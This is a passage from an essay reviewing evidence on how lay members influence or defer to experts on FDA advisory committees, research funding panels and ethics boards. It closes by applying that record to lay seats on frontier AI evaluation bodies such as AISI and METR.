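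They put more weight on the end of voting aloud, after which members could no longer answer "yes, but" and leave the chair to decide what that meant. Abstentions rose from 0.5% of individual votes to 4.1%, perhaps because members who would once have given a qualified yes had no other way to express their doubts.

With samples of 38 and 83, the fall in unanimity could be due to chance. Larger studies found a bigger drop, from 48% to 29% in Newham and Midjord's data.

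### Estimating how many votes followed the herd

A vote can be unanimous because members copied one another or because the answer was obvious. Newham and Midjord tried to separate the two with a statistical model. The model assumes that every question has a correct answer and that each member forms a private opinion, which is sometimes wrong. One type of member votes on that opinion alone, while the other, which they call the "herd type", also treats earlier votes as evidence.

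A simplified example shows how this can change a vote. Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and each member's private opinion is right 80% of the time, close to what the researchers estimated. A member whose own opinion is no thinks there is a 20% chance that yes is correct. One earlier yes vote raises that chance to 50%, and a second raises it to 80%. On average, members in the study needed to be about 58% sure before voting yes, so two earlier yes votes would change this member's vote.

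After 2007, members could no longer see earlier votes, so the researchers used votes from that period to help estimate how cautious and well informed members were when herding was impossible. They then used the order of votes before 2007 to help estimate how many members had responded to the people before them. They estimated that 48% of members were herd types, but that only about 9% of votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted differently without seeing the others. The second figure is much lower because earlier votes usually agreed with what the member already thought.

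These figures are for all committee members, most of whom were scientists. Estimates for particular kinds of member are much less certain. An estimated 55% of temporary members were herd types, compared with 38% of regular members, 45% of consumer representatives and 32% of patient representatives. Newham and Midjord describe patient representatives as the least likely to be influenced by earlier votes, but the margin of error is wide, so they might have been as easily influenced as anyone else. The results give no sign that lay members were much more prone to herding than scientists.

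In the model, consumer and patient representatives also appear less well informed than regular members. This is plausible, but it partly follows from the method, which treats agreement with the majority as a sign of good information. A representative who is right when most of the scientists are wrong would therefore get a lower rating. The model does allow for differences in caution. Consumer representatives needed to be 67% sure before voting yes, compared with 49% for patient representatives.

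A simpler comparison looks at votes before and after 2007, when committees switched from voting in turn to voting all at once. Before the switch, consumer representatives were about one percentage point less likely than similar members to vote yes. Afterward, they were 13 points less likely. Patient representatives showed no clear change. One explanation is that consumer representatives had doubts all along but did not act on them while they could see the scientists voting yes.

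The comparison is good evidence that consumer representatives voted more distinctively after the reform, but weaker evidence that voting in turn had held them back. When votes were visible, consumer representatives were not clearly more likely than other members to match the vote before theirs. Different people also held the seats in the two periods, and some may have been more sceptical of new drugs. In addition, Congress tightened the rules on financial conflicts in 2007, which changed who could serve.

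*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of heart device panels, gives some reason to doubt that herding is general. It reports that members who voted later were more likely to end up in the minority, as the last five did on Celebrex. However, the study left out unanimous votes, where successful herding would be easiest to find.

Simultaneous voting may also have changed what members said before they voted. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examined transcripts of 563 drug and device meetings from 1999 to 2016. After the reform, discussions covered a wider range of topics, members asked each other more questions, and speaking time was more equal. The wider discussion accounted for most of the fall in unanimous votes. The suggested reason is that members can no longer wait to hear their colleagues' votes, so they have to find out what their colleagues think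 before the vote.

If this is right, the reform could help lay members even when they don't intend to copy anyone, because scientists would have more reason to ask for their opinions. But the study did not report results for lay members separately. It also can't fully rule out that later meetings dealt with harder questions, which would produce both broader discussions and more disagreement. The drugs that committees recommended after 2007 were less likely to need a serious safety warning or to leave the market, which suggests the advice improved.

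### The committees in 2026

The FDA still asks committees to vote on particular treatments. In July 2026 one met to vote on therapies for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. But Daval's study found that the number of committees the agency consulted, and the number it asked to vote, fell between 2010 and 2021. This decline gave consumer and patient representatives fewer chances to influence the agency through committees.

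The choice of scientists can matter more than the presence of lay members. In July, another committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The panel included experts who promote these unapproved drugs, which the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., favours (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). The vote was so close that one or two sceptical lay members could have changed the result, but so could a different selection of experts.

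On 30 September the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for new scientific members and published a separate notice seeking consumer representatives. This gives the agency a chance to address the complaint that people in the consumer seats do not represent consumers. Kanter and Mankowitz want it to ask candidates more directly about their organisations' funding. The current disclosure form covers such ties only in a section headed "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form and is easy to overlook.

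## Lay reviewers on medical research funding panels

The FDA's records show how each committee member voted, but not what the member thought before hearing from the scientists. Many medical research funders record reviewers' scores both before and after discussion. A few lead reviewers read each application, write a critique and score it alone, then score it again after discussing it with the rest of the panel. Comparing the two scores shows how far each lead reviewer moved and in which direction, which interviews, transcripts and vote counts can't do.

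Lay people rarely get to give these scores. *UK research funding bodies' views towards public participation in health-related research decisions*, an interview study, found only two funders with lay members on their grant review committees and two others that had tried it and stopped. The committees with lay members had one or two each, and people at these funders often found them less active and less empowered than the experts. Much of the numerical evidence comes from the United States, where two funders have given lay reviewers a larger role.

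### Breast cancer survivors on Defense Department panels

The US Department of Defense has run a breast cancer research programme since 1993. Rich and Andejeski (1998), who directed the programme and its consumer side, report that it had made about 1,800 grants and received more than $878 million from Congress. Its consumer reviewers were breast cancer survivors who judged detailed scientific proposals alongside scientists. In fiscal year 1998, 82% of the research it funded was laboratory research, where the experience of being a patient gives little guidance.

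Survivors needed a nomination from a breast cancer organisation, and staff then ranked their applications. Each panel had one newcomer and one mentor who had served before, so the newcomer had an ally from the start. Few of the ethics boards described earlier gave new lay members as much help.

Andejeski and colleagues surveyed reviewers before and after they served on panels between 1995 and 1997. CDMRP's *Consumer Inclusion in Breast Cancer Scientific Peer Review Panels*, a poster from the office that runs the programme, reports that 1,387 of 2,141 participants (65%) returned both questionnaires. Both scientists and consumers were more supportive of having consumers on the panels after serving together. Similar proportions of each group said that features of an application such as scientific merit and innovation influenced their judgement.

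The scientists' support may have grown because consumers made good points, or simply because they caused less trouble than the scientists expected. Before the survey, the programme's questions included whether consumers would slow meetings down or make irrelevant comments. A consumer who said almost nothing would have relieved a scientist with those worries. The poster also lists weaknesses in the study: it used a convenience sample, mentors answered in more than one year, and people may have responded differently because they knew they were being studied.

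Consumers could not have moved a panel's average score very far. They made up about 15% of the people surveyed. If that was also their share of a typical panel, and they scored an application a full point worse than the scientists did, they would change the average by only 0.15 points. That could decide whether an application close to the funding line was funded, but would matter for hardly any others. *Researchers, Patients, and Stakeholders Evaluating Comparative-Effectiveness Research* (Forsythe, Frank and colleagues, 2018) similarly reports, from several funders' surveys and focus groups, that participants generally valued consumer reviewers even where those reviewers had a limited effect on final scores.

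### The first round at PCORI

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a nonprofit that Congress authorised in 2010, gives lay reviewers more weight. It funds research that compares treatments, and its panels have two scientists for every one patient and one "stakeholder". The patient reviewers include carers and patient advocates. The stakeholders include doctors, insurers and people from industry, so many of them are not lay members in the usual sense.

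PCORI's first funding round, in November 2012, had two stages. Three scientists scored each of the 480 applications online, and the best 152 went forward. Two different scientists, a patient and a stakeholder then scored each of these, and a panel of 21 discussed and scored the best 98. PCORI funded 25. *Engaging patients and stakeholders in research proposal review* (Fleurence, Forsythe and colleagues, 2014) found little agreement between the scientists and the patient and stakeholder reviewers before the discussion, and much stronger agreement across the panel afterwards.

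Only 13 of the final top 25 proposals had ranked in the top 25 when scientists alone scored them. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, takes this as a sign that patients and stakeholders influenced which projects got money. They may have, but the second stage also brought in different scientists and added a discussion, and either could have changed the ranking.

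The 12 changes to PCORI's top 25 are not evidence that lay reviewers made a difference, because two groups of experts often choose different projects too. The same review describes a Canadian competition in which an 11-member committee and pairs of reviewers judged the same 32 proposals. Their agreement on what to fund was only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two groups of scientists judged 480 applications independently and their average scores had a correlation of 0.6, their top 25s would have only about eight applications in common. PCORI's two stages had 13 in common, perhaps because the second group of lead reviewers could see the first group's scores.

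Letting reviewers see earlier scores also weakens the test for deference, which compares scores before and after discussion. A patient who knows that three scientists liked an application may defer to them before writing down a "first" score, and the comparison would not show it.

### Whose first scores predicted the result

PCORI later dropped the two-stage process. In *Scientist, Patient, and Stakeholder Roles in Research Application Review*, Forsythe, Frank and colleagues analysed 1,312 applications from five rounds between 2013 and 2015. The reviewers were 254 scientists, 139 patients and 142 stakeholders. They scored applications from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), and panels discussed about half of them.

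Patients and stakeholders gave more generous first scores than scientists, averaging 4.2 compared with 4.9 (lower is better). In 2012 they had seemed harsher than scientists, so lay reviewers don't lean consistently in one direction. The 0.7-point gap was small relative to the standard deviation within each group, about two points. All three groups changed their overall scores on more than half of the applications they discussed, and they agreed more afterwards.

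The scientists' initial ratings of an application's technical merit were the best predictor of both the scientists' and the patients' final scores. Patients did not have to rate technical merit, so the analysis could not test whether their opinion of it would have predicted final scores as well. Final scores were also related to at least one initial rating from each group, so the patients' initial opinions were relevant too.

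The funding decisions are more troubling for anyone who wants patients to have a distinctive influence. *Unique Review Criteria and Patient and Stakeholder Reviewers* (2018), the published version of the analysis, reports that all three groups' first ratings of a study's potential to improve care helped predict whether it was funded. But for "patient-centeredness", the criterion that patients should know most about, only the scientists' first ratings helped predict funding. One possible reason is that each application had two scientists and one patient as lead reviewers, so chance would have affected the scientists' combined rating less. Patients may also have given most applications similar marks on this criterion, which would make any link to funding hard to detect.

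Patients' judgement looks better in a British comparison. The National Institute for Health Research's funding boards consider written opinions from outside reviewers, including patients, before making decisions. McArdle, Payne and colleagues, in *Influences of Independent Peer Reviewer Scores*, compared 1,599 reviewers' scores with the boards' decisions on 295 applications from 2015. They measured how often a reviewer of each type would score a randomly chosen successful application above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, counting ties as half. The figure was 64% for patients, 66% for subject experts, 61% for clinicians, and 60% for health economists and methodologists, compared with 50% expected by chance.

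No single type of reviewer predicted the decisions well, and patients' scores predicted them about as well as professionals' scores did. The average of all the reviewers' scores did better, at 77%. The boards had the reviews when they decided, so patients may have influenced the decisions, or they may have reached the same conclusions independently.

### How far lay reviewers moved

Convergence after a discussion doesn't reveal who moved. PCORI (2013) published some figures on this from a round with 440 applications and 173 reviewers.

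| | Scientists | Patients | Other stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a score by more than one point | 48% | 50% | 57% |
| Changed a score by more than two points | 16% | 26% | 31% |
| Agreed that other reviewers had influenced their final scores | 77% | 78% | 78% |

Scientists, patients and stakeholders were about equally likely to change a score by more than one point, but patients and stakeholders were more likely to make a large change. This could be a sign of deference. One reviewer thought patients had censored themselves because they felt "they didn't have a right to their opinion, the scientists did".

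However, stakeholders made large changes to their scores most often, and many of them were doctors or other professionals. PCORI also didn't report whether reviewers' scores had moved towards the scientists' scores or away from them. And patients who scored an application without assessing its methods had more to learn from the discussion than the scientists did. A patient who finds out that a trial is too small to answer its question ought to change the score a lot.

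Reviewers' own accounts suggest that scientists and lay reviewers influenced each other. In the 925 survey responses Forsythe and colleagues analysed, more than 80% of each group in every round agreed that others had influenced their final scores. Between 40% and 53% of scientists strongly agreed, depending on the round, compared with 31% to 45% of patients. Fewer than ten patients and stakeholders complained that scientists dominated the conversation. One patient explained why technical merit mattered most, rather than simply deferring to the scientists: "if you cannot perform the study then the money is poorly spent".

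These answers are less reliable than the scores. PCORI's staff ran the survey, and reviewers may have said that colleagues changed their minds out of politeness. The answers also don't show how much reviewers were influenced, since a scientist who moved by half a point and a patient who abandoned a firm opinion could both agree that others had influenced them.

### Why convergence does not prove deference

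Suppose a patient scores an application 3, which is good, and a scientist scores it 7, which is poor. After the discussion, their scores are one point apart. At least three things could explain the change.

| What happened in the discussion | Patient's score | Scientist's score | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each persuaded the other | 3 → 4 | 7 → 5 | 4 | 1 |
| The patient assumed the scientist must be right | 3 → 6 | 7 → 7 | 4 | 1 |
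| The scientist showed the patient a serious flaw in the trial | 3 → 6 | 7 → 7 | 4 | 1 |

Researchers can't distinguish these cases by the gap alone. They can identify the first by looking at how far each person moved, because the scientist moved further than the patient. Professionals and patients likewise both changed their priorities in Boivin's trial in Quebec. But the second and third cases have identical scores, even though the patient deferred in one and learned something in the other.

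Being outnumbered can also make a patient look deferential. Suppose the two lead scientists and the stakeholder all give a 7 and the patient gives a 3, for an average of 6. If each person moves halfway to the average, the patient moves by 1.5 points and the others by half a point. The patient has moved three times as far, even though all four gave the average the same weight. A scientist who alone gave a 3 would have moved just as far.

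Scientists converge with one another too. *NIH peer review* found that assigned reviewers' scores varied considerably less after discussion. Some convergence between patients and scientists would therefore be normal even if patients had no particular respect for scientists. However, *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves a proposal across the funding line in only 10–13% of cases.

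The initial disagreement may have little to do with being lay either. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers. Reviewers chosen for subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members. The study did not examine lay reviewers separately, but it suggests that a patient and a scientist who disagree about an application might have disagreed even if both had been scientists.

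### A comparison that could separate deference from learning

PCORI could answer part of the question with scores it already has. Each application had two lead scientists, so researchers could compare cases where one scientist disagreed with the other three lead reviewers with cases where the patient did. If the patients moved their scores further towards the group's than the scientists did, being outnumbered could not explain the difference. But the patients might still have moved further because they were learning about the methods.

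A funder would need to control what reviewers hear between their two scores to separate learning from deference. Each patient could score an application alone, then read the same written criticism of it before scoring again. Half of the patients, chosen at random, would see a scientist's name and job on the criticism, and the other half would see a patient's. Everyone would have the same reasons to change their score, so any extra change among those who saw the scientist's name would be due to the scientist's standing. To avoid deceiving anyone, the funder could use criticisms that a scientist and a patient had both made, and name only one of them. A third group could score the application twice without reading any criticism, to show how much scores change on a second look.

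PCORI's later records suggest how large such an experiment would have to be. In *Examination of Adapting the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute’s Multistakeholder Application Review Processes*, Forsythe, Bloodworth and colleagues examined 2,897 reviews from 2017 to 2021, a period in which the pandemic moved panels online. Reviewers changed their scores by an average of 0.8 points in person and 0.7 online, a difference that could be due to chance. Given how much these changes varied, the experiment would need about 270 reviews by patients under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra change of 0.3 points. If patients wrote a quarter of the reviews, as PCORI's usual ratio implies, the institute would need three or four years to collect that many.

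Newer schemes have not filled the gap. *Time, trust, and relationships*, published in 2025, describes a small American programme in which one community reviewer and one academic independently scored each of seven applications, and staff combined the scores. Independent scoring prevents the lay reviewer from deferring to the academic in a meeting, but it also prevents the two from learning from each other. Without a second score, nobody can measure deference or learning.

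The experiment should also record a separate score for each criterion. It would be sensible for patients to defer to a scientist on technical merit, but more worrying if the scientist's name also changed their opinion of whether a study addressed something they care about.

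## Why lay members defer and when they prevail

The committees described so far differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why lay members changed decisions on some and not others. The table compares them on the features most likely to matter. A dash means researchers did not record the feature.

| Committee | Lay share | Lay vote? | Main lay task | Open to the public? | Experts disagreed openly? | Evidence | Observed influence |
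|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research ethics boards | Often 1 or 2 of about 15 | Yes | Consent forms | Usually not | – | Recordings, interviews | Clearer forms, few known decisive interventions |
| University of Utah's Panel C | 8 of 10 | Yes | Full reviews | – | – | University's own accounts | Consent wording, more translation |
| New Zealand ethics committees | About half | Yes | Information sheets | – | – | Interviews with 8 members | Equal standing by their own account, a few decisions changed |
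| British Phase I committees | About a third | Yes | Unclear | – | – | 20 interviews | Experts set the priorities |
| Swedish animal ethics committees | 6 of 14 | Yes | Weighing harm against benefit | – | – | Survey | Low, according to animal organisations' members |
| US biosafety committees | At least 2 members, often scientists | Yes | Community's concerns | In principle | Sometimes | Survey of chairs, 3 meetings | Very little, according to 44% of public-sector chairs |
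| Cambridge board, 1976 | 7 of 8 | Yes | One question for four months | Partly | Yes | Documents, members' accounts | City adopted its safeguards |
| NICE guideline committees | At least 2 of 13–15 | Yes | Patients' experience | – | Sometimes | Observation, interviews | Four contributions to the choice of outcomes |
| NICE patient experts | Witnesses only | No | Describing a disease | Partly | – | Observation, interviews | Small, with one clear exception |
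| Quebec priority meetings | Over a quarter | Joint agreement | Choosing among 37 measures | – | – | Randomised trial | Professionals moved towards patients' priorities |
| US drug advisory committees | About 2 of 15 | Yes | Same questions as scientists | Yes | Often | Voting records | Votes differ modestly and seldom decide the result |
| PCORI funding panels | About a quarter | Scores | Scoring applications | No | Sometimes | Scores, surveys | Some effect on scores, less than scientists had |

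The proportion of lay members explains little about when they defer and when they prevail. Lay people held eight of the ten seats on Utah's panel, yet its best documented effect on a study was on the wording of a consent form. In Quebec, patients were little more than a quarter of the people at the meetings, but they changed what professionals chose. Lay influence is clearest in Cambridge and Quebec, where several lay people worked together on a single subject and had time to learn about it.

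The quality of the evidence varies too. The Quebec researchers ran a trial that could detect a change in priorities, whereas the British and New Zealand researchers had only interviews, so some committees may have had more lay influence than the studies could show.

### Facts that only one member knows

Lay members are especially useful when they know something the others don't, such as what a medical procedure feels like. Psychologists have found that groups are bad at using information that only one member has, even when all members have the same status.

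In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four American students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read everything about all three candidates. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and each read a different two. These groups still had all the facts between them, and Stasser and Titus had warned everyone that other members might have different information.

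Of the 18 groups in which every member had read all the information, 83% chose candidate A. Only 18% of the 38 groups with split information did, and discussion did not correct their mistake. Afterwards, members of these groups remembered more good points about the winning candidate, most of which they had all known from the start.

Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 20% chance of mentioning it. In a committee of ten, a fact that everybody knows has an 89% chance of coming up (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 20% for a fact that only the lay member knows. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so facts against the most popular option are even less likely to come up.

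*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of about 4,800 groups. It measured the bias towards shared information as a correlation, which would be near 0 if groups spent equal time on what everyone knew and what only one member knew. The correlation was 0.69 overall and 0.86 on questions with no provably correct answer, although the second figure comes from only four studies. Many committee questions, such as whether a risk is acceptable, have no provably correct answer. Groups also shared less information when their members were less alike, which is discouraging for anyone who adds lay members to bring in different knowledge.

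A later meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information (cited in Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024, *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*). In Sharika and colleagues' own experiment, 23 of 44 groups chose the right candidate for a university post. Participants knew that one candidate was best and that every fact counted equally, which may have helped. The successful groups did not clearly talk for longer than the others, so extra meeting time may not solve the problem.

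Whether members bring up facts the others lack matters more. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the decision depended only on how much unshared information the group discussed. By this measure, a lay member who only repeats what the scientists have said does not improve the decision, however long he or she speaks.

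### Status and speaking time

Members of real committees also differ in status. In *Social Status in Jury Deliberations* (1957), Strodtbeck, James and Hawkins analysed 49 mock juries drawn from real jury pools. Jurors with higher-status jobs tended to speak more, and other jurors tended to rate them as more helpful. All the jurors had heard the same recorded trial, so the high-status ones did not have more information about the case.

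These problems also affect doctors. Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, formed 24 teams, each with two doctors at different stages of training and a medical student. Members watched different versions of an interview with an actor playing a patient, then agreed on possible diagnoses. The teams made more mistakes when a crucial fact appeared in only one version. They had a clear hierarchy, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the problem came from status and how much from how the researchers divided the facts.

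On committees, lack of status and lack of knowledge are also hard to separate. On the two Alzheimer's guideline panels, for example, doctors without specialist knowledge of the subject spoke as little as the patients did.

Giving lay members equal influence would not always improve a committee's decisions. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes experiments in which pairs of people jointly judged what they had seen. Pairs with similar ability did better than their better member did alone, but pairs with very different ability did worse. If a lay member and a toxicologist weighted their opinions on a dose equally, they might also do worse than the toxicologist alone.

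### When a minority changes minds

Stasser and Titus's groups also show how hard it is for one person to persuade a group. In 25 groups, three members initially preferred one candidate and the fourth preferred another, and the fourth member's candidate never won. The seven groups that chose A despite split information each included at least two people who already favoured A.

A minority of two can have some effect even when it is plainly wrong. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux, in *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task* (1969), showed blue slides to groups of six that included two people secretly working for the researchers. When these two called every slide green, the other four said green about 8% of the time. When the two said green only two-thirds of the time, the others said it about 1% of the time. In groups without the two, people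 almost never said green.

Minorities are usually advised to be consistent, but this advice is hard for a lay member to follow. Repeating an objection at every meeting may convince colleagues that it is serious, or that the member has a fixed agenda. The animal organisations' members on Swedish committees have presumably been fairly consistent, yet they feel they have little influence. They are also only two of 14 members, whereas Moscovici's minority made up a third of the group.

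The bias against unshared facts could be larger or smaller in standing committees than in laboratory groups, most of which consist of students who meet once to discuss an invented problem. Members of a standing committee know each other, which seems to help. In Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale's *Group composition and decision making*, groups that included people who already knew each other were better than groups of strangers at identifying a criminal suspect when each member had different clues. Higher stakes may help less. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that paid participants according to their choices and gave them all the same goals, yet most groups still chose the worse option.

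In other ways the laboratory task is easier than a committee's. Every student could understand every fact about the candidates and see why it was relevant. A patient on a committee may not realise that their experience matters to the decision, and the scientists may not regard it as evidence. The experiments therefore show why a committee might ignore what its lay member knows, but not how often that happens.

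### Testing the conditions for influence

Researchers and committee members have suggested several conditions that help lay members influence decisions. US drug committees meet some of these conditions, since experts often disagree in public and everyone votes at the same time, yet consumer and patient representatives seldom decide the result. They have about two votes in 15 on a question that is largely technical.

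Comparisons give some support to the idea that lay members need a question they are competent to judge. On the recorded American ethics boards, community members focused more than other reviewers on what participants would learn from the consent process. On PCORI's panels, patients' final scores were closely related to scientists' ratings of technical merit. However, competence doesn't guarantee influence. NICE's lay members rarely spoke about which outcomes mattered to patients, and only the scientists' first ratings of "patient-centeredness" helped predict which applications PCORI funded.

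The evidence that having an ally helps comes from laboratory comparisons and the opinions of committee members. An ally has to agree with the lay member, and another lay person may not. In Sweden, lay members from political parties often disagreed with those from animal organisations. A scientist who shares the lay member's doubt could therefore be more useful than a second lay member who doesn't.

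The best evidence for having members judge independently comes from the FDA's change to simultaneous voting, after which consumer representatives' votes differed more from those of other members. That change applied to votes cast after discussion. Writing down opinions beforehand is a different measure, and it may achieve little if nobody else sees them. Stasser and Titus's participants wrote down their preferences and all the facts they could remember before their groups met, and most of the groups with split information still chose badly. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of later research, however, reports that people who try to recall relevant facts before a meeting are more likely to mention what only they know. A committee could circulate the written opinions, so that a lay member's point would reach the others even if he or she stayed silent.

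Evidence on open disagreement among experts is mixed. Such disagreement helped the Cambridge board and a patient on one of NICE's committees, but these are single cases. Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, so in some groups they gave half the members reasons to prefer B and the other half reasons to prefer C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% of the split-information groups in which everyone had reasons to prefer B, though the difference could be due to chance. Disagreement may therefore help lay members mainly when some experts already agree with them, as in Cambridge and at NICE. Committees can also create disagreement by asking someone to argue against the favourite option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that did this made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could be a serious problem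 for members who have to keep working together.

Disagreement among specialists may also help lay members judge how uncertain the science is. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans 2002) explains that people outside a research field are often more certain of its findings than the specialists are, because they learn about them from simplified accounts. A lay member who watches two specialists argue will get a more accurate impression of the uncertainty than one who reads an agreed summary.

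No study compares committees whose chairs invite lay members to speak with committees whose chairs don't. At NICE, three of the four lay contributions to the choice of outcomes came after somebody asked a lay member to speak or say more, but how often such invitations failed to produce a contribution is not recorded. Laboratory comparisons are encouraging. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups shared more information when their discussions were structured, for example by a format that ensured everyone took part. In Larson, Christensen and colleagues' *Diagnosing groups* (1996), which studied teams of three physicians, leaders repeated more facts than other members did, and increasingly repeated unshared facts as the discussion went on. A chair could likewise repeat a lay member's point, even without agreeing with it.

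The case for giving lay members a defined task rests mainly on opinions. Lay members in Britain and New Zealand were often unsure of their role. Patients in Quebec had a clear task and more influence, but they also had preparation, pay, allies and a skilled moderator, so the task may not explain their influence. A defined task can also be the wrong one. On the recorded American boards, community members were less active than other members when they had an application to review, and contributed markedly more when they had none.

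The evidence on lay members' power to delay consists only of accounts by one American chair and some New Zealand lay members. In both countries, lay members needed the rest of the committee to support the delay. The power to delay may therefore be a sign of influence they already have rather than its source.

### The dilemma of training

Training could help lay members judge more questions competently. Charity employees on NICE's committees, who knew the field from their jobs, suggested outcomes when other patients stayed silent. But lay members who learn the field may stop noticing what confuses a newcomer, and they may adopt the experts' priorities. Lay members of the British drug trial committees had a reason to adopt them, because talking about the science brought standing. Nobody has compared trained and untrained lay members on the same applications, so the evidence for both the benefit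 and the danger consists of opinions and individual cases.

Lay members may be able to learn to question experts without becoming experts of the same kind. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, distinguish "contributory expertise", the ability to do a field's work, from "interactional expertise", the ability to discuss that work as its practitioners do. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners at length. Sports coaches who never played the sport have it, and so do some journalists and managers of technical projects. Collins and Evans argue that nobody could assess grant applications without it, since reviewers have to judge work they don't do themselves.

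Their main example is Collins himself, who in the mid-1990s began a long immersion among physicists who search for gravitational waves, or ripples in space-time. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had reduced unwanted noise to the necessary level, so the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power-recycling", a way of increasing the light inside the detector. It had not, although the large detectors would need it. Barish conceded that power-recycling could add new noise, but he thought this was a problem hard work could solve, not a fundamental one.

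A newcomer could have asked a general version of this question, which is whether the scientists had tested the equipment in the way they intended to use it. Members of the Cambridge board similarly doubted whether tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. But Collins needed years of conversation to know which difference mattered and to follow up on the answer. He also had expert help, because he based his argument on the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist who disagreed with the director.

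Collins's fluency did not make him agree with the project's director, which is some evidence that people can learn a field without adopting its leaders' views. But he was unusually free to disagree, because his career was in sociology and did not depend on the physicists' approval as a junior physicist's would. A lay member who hopes to be reappointed by the institution under review has less freedom.

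Few lay members could become as fluent as Collins. After nearly a decade of immersion, he passed a test in which judges tried to tell his written answers from those of a gravitational-wave physicist, although the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove clues in the style. A lay member who attends a three-hour meeting every month for six years spends 216 hours in meetings, which is less than six full-time weeks and is usually divided among many subjects.

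Short training courses carry another risk. Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation of a science can make people think they understand it when they don't. A half-day briefing could therefore make lay members more confident in the experts without improving their questions. Practice at questioning scientists, with feedback on which answers were evasive, might be a better use of the time than a lecture on genetics.

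Lay members don't need training for everything they do. In their 2002 paper, Collins and Evans reject the term "lay expertise" because it suggests that anyone can be an expert. They argue instead that experience makes some people without formal qualifications experts, such as sheep farmers who know how their animals behave. Similarly, a patient who has had a painful procedure is already an expert on what it is like. Collins and Evans also separate technical judgement from the rights that people have as citizens or because a decision affects them. Whether a benefit is worth a risk is partly a matter of those rights, so lay members can have a legitimate say in it without mastering the science.

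Collins and Evans also argue that scientists outside their own specialism have no more authority on a technical question than other citizens. This seems too strong for committee work. A cardiologist may know little about toxicology but can probably still spot a trial that is too small. Hapeshi's proposal to recruit ethics committee members for their skills drew on Collins and Evans's categories, but it is not independent support for their theory because they supervised her thesis.

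A committee could resolve the dilemma by dividing the work, with recent recruits reading consent forms and experienced lay members questioning scientists. The US Defense Department's breast cancer panels already pair a newcomer with a mentor, and New Zealand's six-year limit ensures a supply of new members.

Committees could also test whether the dilemma is real. They could train a randomly chosen half of their new lay members, and ask a separate group of patients to mark the passages they didn't understand in consent forms. After a year, researchers could compare how many of those passages the trained and untrained members had noticed, and how often their questions had led to new conditions. If trained members raised more useful questions but missed more of the confusing passages, committees would need both trained and untrained members.

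## What the record predicts for lay seats on bodies evaluating frontier AI

Two of the best-known bodies that test frontier AI are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a government department, and METR, an American nonprofit. AISI tests leading models before and after release and works with companies to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. METR measures how much models can do on their own and assesses whether people could lose control of them.

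Neither body decides whether a company may release a model. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help develop standards but does not seek to impose requirements on developers. A lay member could therefore change an evaluator's advice without changing what the company does.

Tests are becoming harder to design. METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and have reached up to 27 hours. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report*, so it has had to build longer ones. The essay *We're actually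 running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Evaluating a model involves four decisions: what to test, what a result means, how much risk is acceptable, and what to publish. Lay members of other technical committees had more influence on some kinds of question than on others, so their influence would probably differ across these four decisions.

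### Choosing what to test

Choosing tests for an AI model resembles choosing health outcomes on NICE's guideline committees, where lay members rarely commented on the technical team's plans. An evaluator that can run only 50 long tasks might use all of them on software and learn nothing about whether the model could talk a pensioner out of her savings. A lay member might think of this, but lay members at NICE usually made such suggestions after being asked.

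Some choices about tests are also ethical. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an evaluator named Canal says that testing whether models can exploit serious unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws. He puts the price of one at $50,000 to $100,000 and says he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A lay member can help decide whether a safety organisation should trade in that market.

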